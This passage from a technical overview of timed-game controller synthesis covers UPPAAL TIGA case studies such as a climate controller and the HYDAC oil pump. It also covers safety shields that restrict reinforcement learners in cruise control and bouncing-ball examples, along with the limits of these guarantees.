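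The first query required the estimated temperature to change in the right direction after every decision. A controller could satisfy this query using only its own heater and fan, without cooperating with its neighbours. Jessen and colleagues therefore added an objective function and required every decision to score at least as well as all permitted alternatives. They could change the function to produce controllers with different priorities.

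For temperature alone, TIGA produced the same controller that an earlier project had worked out by hand. That project did not try to add humidity, because the number of cases would have grown exponentially. With TIGA, adding humidity required only small changes to the model, and the tool computed a new controller in seconds. Jessen and colleagues tested the controllers in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems, and all of them reached stable temperature and humidity. A controller that weighted humidity at 75% used the heaters and fans more than one that weighted temperature at 75%, but it stabilised the climate sooner.

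Jessen and colleagues did not test the generated code in a real stable, but a hand-designed temperature controller identical to the generated one had already run in one. The temperature there oscillated as in the simulation but went beyond its limits, mainly because air leaked between zones.

The case provides little evidence about timed games, because the model has no clocks and the environment and the controller take turns. Jessen and colleagues chose TIGA partly because few similar tools existed. David, Grunnet and colleagues later repeated the case in *Application of Model-Checking Technology to Controller Synthesis*, using a general program that transfers TIGA strategies, including those with clocks, to Simulink. The transferred controller can act only at fixed time steps, whereas TIGA's proof assumes continuous time, so users need to check in simulation that the controller still works.

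### The HYDAC oil pump

Timing is central to the second industrial case, which came from the company HYDAC Electronic. A machine draws oil from a pressurised container, the accumulator, and a pump refills it. The controller decides when to switch the pump on and off. In 2009, Cassez, Jessen and colleagues, in *Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers*, used TIGA to design a controller that meets these conditions:

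- The accumulator must always contain between 4.9 and 25.1 litres of oil.
- The pump must stay on or off for at least two seconds after each switch.
- The machine's oil use follows a known 20-second cycle, but whenever the machine is drawing oil, the rate may differ from its expected value by up to 0.1 litres per second.

For two seconds of each cycle, the machine uses 2.5 litres per second, while the pump can supply only 2.2. The controller therefore has to build up a reserve. It should also keep the average volume low, because more oil raises the pressure, which increases wear and the energy the pump uses.

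TIGA cannot handle the full system, which combines clocks with a continuously changing oil volume. Cassez and colleagues therefore modelled a single cycle, with time in steps of one second or half a second and volume in tenths of a litre. The controller measures the volume once, at the start, and can then switch the pump on at most twice. It must not react to random variations it cannot measure, so the model tracks only the expected volume. The environment wins if the worst possible variation could take the real volume outside its limits.

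The controller has to be able to repeat its strategy every cycle, so Cassez and colleagues looked for a range of starting volumes from which it can always finish the cycle within a slightly narrower range inside the first. For each starting volume, they tried different values of K in the query `control: A<> Scheduler.END and V_acc<=K`, where V_acc adds up the oil volume over the cycle, to find the lowest total the controller could guarantee. With half-second steps and a safety margin of 0.4 litres, the range was 5.1 to 8.9 litres, and the controller chose among 14 pump schedules.

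These results apply to the simplified model and do not automatically carry over to the real system. *Timed Controller Synthesis* explains that rounding time and volume changes the options of both players, so the simplified game may be easier or harder for the controller than the real one. Cassez, Larsen and colleagues therefore checked all 14 schedules with PHAVer, a tool for verifying systems with continuously changing quantities. They allowed for errors of 0.06 litres in measuring the volume and 0.01 seconds in switching the pump, as well as variations in oil use. Every schedule kept the volume within its limits and returned it to the required range.

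HYDAC had already considered two controllers. The Bang-Bang controller switches the pump on when the volume reaches a lower threshold and off when it reaches an upper one, and PHAVer confirmed that it was safe. The Smart controller calculates new switching times for each cycle from measurements of the previous one. Its 400-line program was too complex for PHAVer, so Cassez and colleagues checked a simplified version with fixed switching times. When oil use varied, this version could violate the volume limits after four cycles. Simulations of the Smart controller had not revealed this problem.

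In a 200-second Simulink simulation, the average volume was 13.45 litres with the Bang-Bang controller, 11.16 with the Smart controller and 7.44 with the best TIGA controller, which was 45% lower than Bang-Bang and 33% lower than Smart. Cassez and colleagues report PHAVer verification results for a TIGA controller with a larger safety margin. That controller averaged 7.64 litres, 43% lower than Bang-Bang and 32% lower than Smart.

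These percentages describe oil volume, which Cassez and colleagues used as an indicator of energy use. They did not measure the energy itself.

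## Safe strategies as shields for learning, and what they guarantee

The winning strategies described so far prescribe one move in each state, but a strategy can also allow several and leave the choice open. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) defines the most permissive winning strategy as the one that allows, at every move, any action that belongs to some winning strategy. It suits a learning system because it removes only the dangerous moves and leaves the learner free to look for the best of the others.

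### When a most permissive strategy exists

If the controller in the one-clock game only has to avoid ℓ5, the most permissive strategy allows both waiting and c1 in ℓ1 while x < 1. At x = 1 it allows only c1, because waiting any longer would enable the environment's edge to ℓ5. In ℓ2, ℓ3 and ℓ4 it allows everything, including waiting forever.

The same construction works for any safety objective. The strategy allows every move that keeps the game among the winning states whatever the environment does. A play that never leaves the winning states never reaches a bad state, so the controller can choose any of the allowed moves at each step. A strategy that allowed any other move would be unsafe, because the environment could then bring the game to a state from which it can force a loss.

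Reachability without a deadline is different because no strategy can allow every winning plan and still guarantee that the controller reaches Goal. In ℓ2 with x ≥ 2, the controller wins if it takes c2 to Goal immediately or after any finite delay. A strategy that includes all these plans must allow waiting at every value of x, so the controller could follow it and still wait forever. Setting a latest time for c2 would prevent this, but it would also exclude winning plans that take c2 later.

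Requiring the controller to reach Goal by z = 5, where z is the clock from the search for the fastest win, solves the problem. The strategy can then allow waiting in ℓ2 until z = 5, when it allows only c2. Missing the deadline, like entering a bad state, happens at a definite time. *Uppaal Stratego* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) accordingly lists safety and time-bounded reachability as the objectives with most permissive strategies. The argument assumes that neither player can prevent time from progressing.

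### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes the resulting costs or rewards, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that work well. This often produces good average behaviour but guarantees nothing about the worst case. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) point out that penalising accidents during training makes them rarer but does not rule them out, and can also worsen performance.

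A shield is a safety strategy that restricts what the learner may do. Roderick Bloem and colleagues, working outside Larsen's group, introduced the term in *Shield Synthesis* (2015), which is about enforcing a specification while a system runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied the idea to learning agents, and in its experiments the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones.

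A shield can work during training, so that the learner chooses only among safe actions, or only after training, when it replaces the unsafe choices of a finished controller. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two and got better controllers by shielding during training. Corrections made afterwards interfere with behaviour that the learner optimised without them. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), which Larsen co-wrote, solves a timed safety game to construct shields that correct the unsafe actions of a timed system.

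### Learning inside a safe strategy

UPPAAL Stratego shields the learner during training. The user supplies a timed game with two additions: probabilities for the environment's behaviour, and costs, such as waiting time, that build up during a run. The tool then proceeds in four steps:

1. It drops the probabilities and costs, which leaves an ordinary timed game.
2. TIGA computes the most permissive safe strategy for that game.
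3. Stratego applies this strategy to the full model, where the probabilities and costs count again.
4. A learning algorithm simulates runs of the restricted model and selects one allowed action for each state, aiming for the lowest expected cost.

The first step removes nothing that affects safety. Costs measure a run but do not influence it. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) explain in *SOS* that probabilities do not matter either, because safety depends only on which moves the environment can make, not on how likely they are.

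Learning cannot break the safety guarantee, because the learned strategy chooses only from the actions that the safe strategy allows. Every run of the learned controller is therefore also a possible run under the safe strategy. TIGA has proved that all these runs avoid the bad states, even against an opponent that tries to reach them. The proof also covers a random environment, since the opponent can make any move that the environment can. A controller with too little training may perform poorly, but it will still be safe.

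There is no such guarantee for cost. Larsen (2019) acknowledges in *Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games* that the original learning method could get stuck on a strategy that was not the best overall, and describes newer methods that find significantly better ones.

One of UPPAAL's worked examples shows the trade-off between safety and speed. A traveller has 60 minutes to get from Aalborg to Sydney, with deliberately unrealistic travel times. A bicycle takes 42 to 45 minutes. A car takes at most 20 minutes in easy traffic, but there is a 1 in 11 chance of heavy traffic, in which the trip can take up to 140 minutes. A train is usually faster than the bicycle but may not run.

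| Strategy | Mean travel time | Arrival within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 28 minutes | about 97% |
| Learned for speed alone | 15.4 minutes | about 94% |
| Safe, with random choices among the allowed moves | 33 minutes | always |
| Learned for speed within the safe strategy | 22.4 minutes | always |

The learner trained only for speed takes the car and is sometimes very late. The learner restricted to the safe strategy usually takes the train and goes back for the bicycle if the train does not run. This restriction makes the average trip seven minutes longer.

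### Cruise control

Larsen and colleagues have returned several times to a 2015 example of adaptive cruise control. A car called Ego follows a car called Front and measures the distance between them with a limited-range sensor. Once per second, Ego chooses whether to accelerate, hold its speed or brake. Front then makes the same kind of choice, so Ego must choose without knowing what Front will do. The distance must always stay above 5.

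When Ego chooses at random, the cars come too close within 100 seconds in about 85% of simulated runs. Two queries produce a better controller:

```
strategy safe = control: A[] dist > 5
strategy safeFast = minE (D) [<=100]: <> time >= 100 under safe
```

The first query makes TIGA compute the safe strategy. When Front is approaching, the smallest distance this strategy allows grows with the square of the closing speed, as braking distances do. But Ego could satisfy the query by not driving at all or by driving backwards. The second query therefore minimises D, the distance added up over 100 seconds, and the words "under safe" restrict the learner to the safe strategy.

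According to UPPAAL, learning cut the average distance from 138 to 24. The difference in speed between the cars ranged from −22 to 30 under the safe strategy, but only from −4 to 4 under the learned one. The safe strategy is a weak baseline because its simulations use random choices among the allowed actions. The figures show how much freedom the safe strategy leaves, but not how the learned controller compares with one an engineer would design.

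### From whole seconds to continuous time

TIGA's proof applies to the model, and the 2015 model simplifies the physics by storing distance and speed as whole numbers and updating them once per second. In simulation, these numbers match the continuous values at every whole second, but the game does not cover the moments in between.

Suppose the distance between the cars is shrinking by 2 metres per second at one decision and, under constant acceleration, growing by 2 metres per second at the next. The average rate is zero, so the distance in the model does not change, although the cars are half a metre closer midway between the two decisions. Real distances also fall between the whole numbers for which TIGA computed the strategy. So the 2015 strategy was safe only for the discretised model.

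Larsen and colleagues closed this gap in 2018 with a set-based Euler method. The ordinary Euler method approximates one solution of a differential equation in small steps. The set-based version starts from a set of states and computes a box that is certain to contain every state the cars could pass through during the second. TIGA then treats an action as safe only if everything in the box is safe. The resulting strategy was only slightly more cautious than the original, but in experiments by Ashok and colleagues, the list that stores the learned strategy grew from 1.8 million entries to 5.9 million.

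The proof still assumes that the equations are accurate. If Ego brakes less well on ice than the model allows, the proof does not cover icy roads. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls the need for a model of which actions are unsafe the main downside of the approach. To compensate, an engineer can make the model pessimistic. For tests in a driving simulator, Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately overestimated the cars' acceleration and underestimated their braking power.

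Too much pessimism leaves the learner with few options or none. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues therefore study shields that tolerate a set level of risk and estimate the environment's probabilities while the learner explores. Suppose the data so far put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, and an optimistic one allows it. More data narrow the range, so the cautious shield can become less strict. But the method needs a complete map of the possible transitions from the start, and data about their probabilities will not reveal a hazard that the modeller left out.

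### Imperfect sensors and late actions

The basic algorithm also assumes the controller always knows the exact state, whereas real controllers rely on a few sensors of limited precision. *Controllers with Minimal Observation Power (Application to Timed Systems)* (Bulychev, Cassez and colleagues, 2012) uses a version of TIGA in which the controller sees only whether certain conditions hold, such as whether a clock is below 5. The controller must keep to its chosen action until one of these conditions changes.

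The algorithm solves such a game by tracking the set of states that fit what the controller has observed. These sets become the states of a new game with perfect information, in which the controller must choose actions that work from every state in the current set. For timed games with a fixed, finite list of conditions, the new game is finite, so the problem remains solvable.

Bulychev and colleagues also compute the cheapest set of sensors that allows a safe controller. To avoid trying every combination, their program skips all sets that cost as much as or more than a set it has found sufficient, and all subsets of any set it has found insufficient.

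Delay is a separate problem, because a command may take effect only after the state has changed. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) illustrates this with a box on a conveyor belt. The box passes a drill and a paint station, then reaches a piston that must kick it off the belt. It spends 8 to 10 seconds at each station, and a kick takes effect either 13 or 22 seconds after the controller orders it.

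Counting from its arrival at the drill, the box reaches the piston after 16 to 20 seconds and leaves it after 24 seconds at the earliest. It is therefore certain to be at the piston between 20 and 24 seconds, so the controller can schedule the kick for 22 seconds as soon as the box arrives at the drill. If the box may spend anywhere from 6 to 10 seconds at each station, it might reach the piston as late as 20 seconds or leave it as early as 18. There is then no moment when the box is certain to be at the piston, and Larsen and Zimmermann find that no other plan works either.

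Games with delayed actions are undecidable if any number of commands can be pending at once, because the queue of commands can then serve as the memory of a general computer. If the queue's length is limited, the game can be translated into an ordinary timed game that existing tools can solve. The translation adds a clock for each possible pending command and records the sequence of pending commands in the locations. On the conveyor belt, orders are at least 8 seconds apart and take at most 22 seconds, so four clocks suffice. The translation can make the game exponentially larger, and the worst-case running time becomes doubly exponential.

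Delay also makes a shield more restrictive. In the driving simulator, Cano Córdoba and colleagues used a shield to keep a reckless driver from colliding with another car at a junction. The longer the delay in observing the other car, the earlier the shield made the driver brake, because it had to allow for everything that car might have done in the meantime. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of half a second and 167 seconds for a delay of one and a half seconds. There were no collisions in any of the scenarios tested. In a similar experiment with pedestrians, however, the car occasionally entered states for which the shield had no safe action, again because of discretisation, as the simulator's continuous motion did not quite match the model.

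### Fitting the strategy into a small device

A controller for a car or a pump often runs on a small chip, but a strategy can take up gigabytes. A neural network could store an approximation in much less space, though Larsen warns that such encodings "may easily destroy the guarantee of safety". If the network is wrong about even one state, it may output an action there that the safe strategy forbids.

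Larsen recommends decision trees, which reach an action through a series of tests such as "is the distance at most 20?". Each leaf, or end point, covers a group of states. Ashok and colleagues allow an action at a leaf only if the strategy allows it in every state there, whereas a standard machine-learning tree would assign the leaf whatever most of those states have in common. If a leaf covers ten states and the strategy permits braking in all ten but holding speed in only eight, their tree permits only braking.

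For cruise control, this reduced the learned strategy from almost 6 million list entries to a tree with 2,713 nodes that makes the same decisions. Ashok and colleagues shrank the tree further by simplifying the safe strategy before learning. Their method merges neighbouring leaves and keeps only the actions that both allow, so the result is still safe but gives the learner fewer choices. Two rounds of merging produced a tree with 1,267 nodes and increased the accumulated distance to Front from 2,627 to 4,240. The smallest tree had 877 nodes and a distance of 14,292. This merging does not work after learning, because the learned strategy has only one action per state and neighbouring leaves usually have different ones.

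### Shields from samples: UPPAAL Coshy

Zones describe clocks exactly because all clocks grow at the same rate. Many systems also contain quantities that follow more complicated equations, and for such systems it is in general undecidable which states can be reached. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes shields for these systems approximately. The tool accepts nonlinear equations, random effects and external program code.

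Their main example is a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit the ball, which works only if it is at least 4 metres up. The ball loses a random part of its speed at each bounce and must never come to rest. The query for a shield resembles TIGA's but also describes a grid:

```
strategy shield = acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop
    { v[-13, 13]:1300, p[0, 11]:550, Ball.location }
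```

The grid divides the velocity v into 1,300 intervals and the height p into 550. With two locations for the ball, it has 1.43 million cells. Coshy picks nine evenly spaced points in each cell, simulates each action from every point until the player's next decision, and records the cells where the ball ends up. It then solves a finite safety game on the grid. The shield allows an action in a cell if all the cells recorded for that action are safe.

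The simulations can miss transitions. All nine points may lead to safe cells while a point between them leads to an unsafe one. A random effect may also have a rare, harmful outcome that does not occur in the few simulations from a cell. In either case, the finite game omits a move that the environment has in the full model, so the shield may allow a dangerous action. The boxes in the set-based Euler method can instead include states that the cars never reach, which makes the strategy more cautious than necessary but not unsafe.

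More sample points reduce the risk of a missed transition but take longer to simulate. A coarse grid can also leave no action that counts as safe. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by changing the quantities that define the grid. When the grid for the ball uses mechanical energy instead of height, 1,300 cells are enough, and Coshy computes the shield in 5 seconds instead of 218.

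Since Coshy cannot prove its shields safe, Brorholt and colleagues test them statistically. Without a shield, a learner trained only to minimise hits never hit the ball, and all 10,000 simulated two-minute runs failed because the ball came to rest. With the shield, the learner hit the ball about 35 times per run, and none of 10,000 runs failed. At 99% confidence, the probability of failure is therefore below 0.053% per run. This bound still allows an average of one failure in about 63 hours of play, and it holds only for the random behaviour in the simulation. TIGA's proofs cover every behaviour of the environment in the model, for runs of any length.
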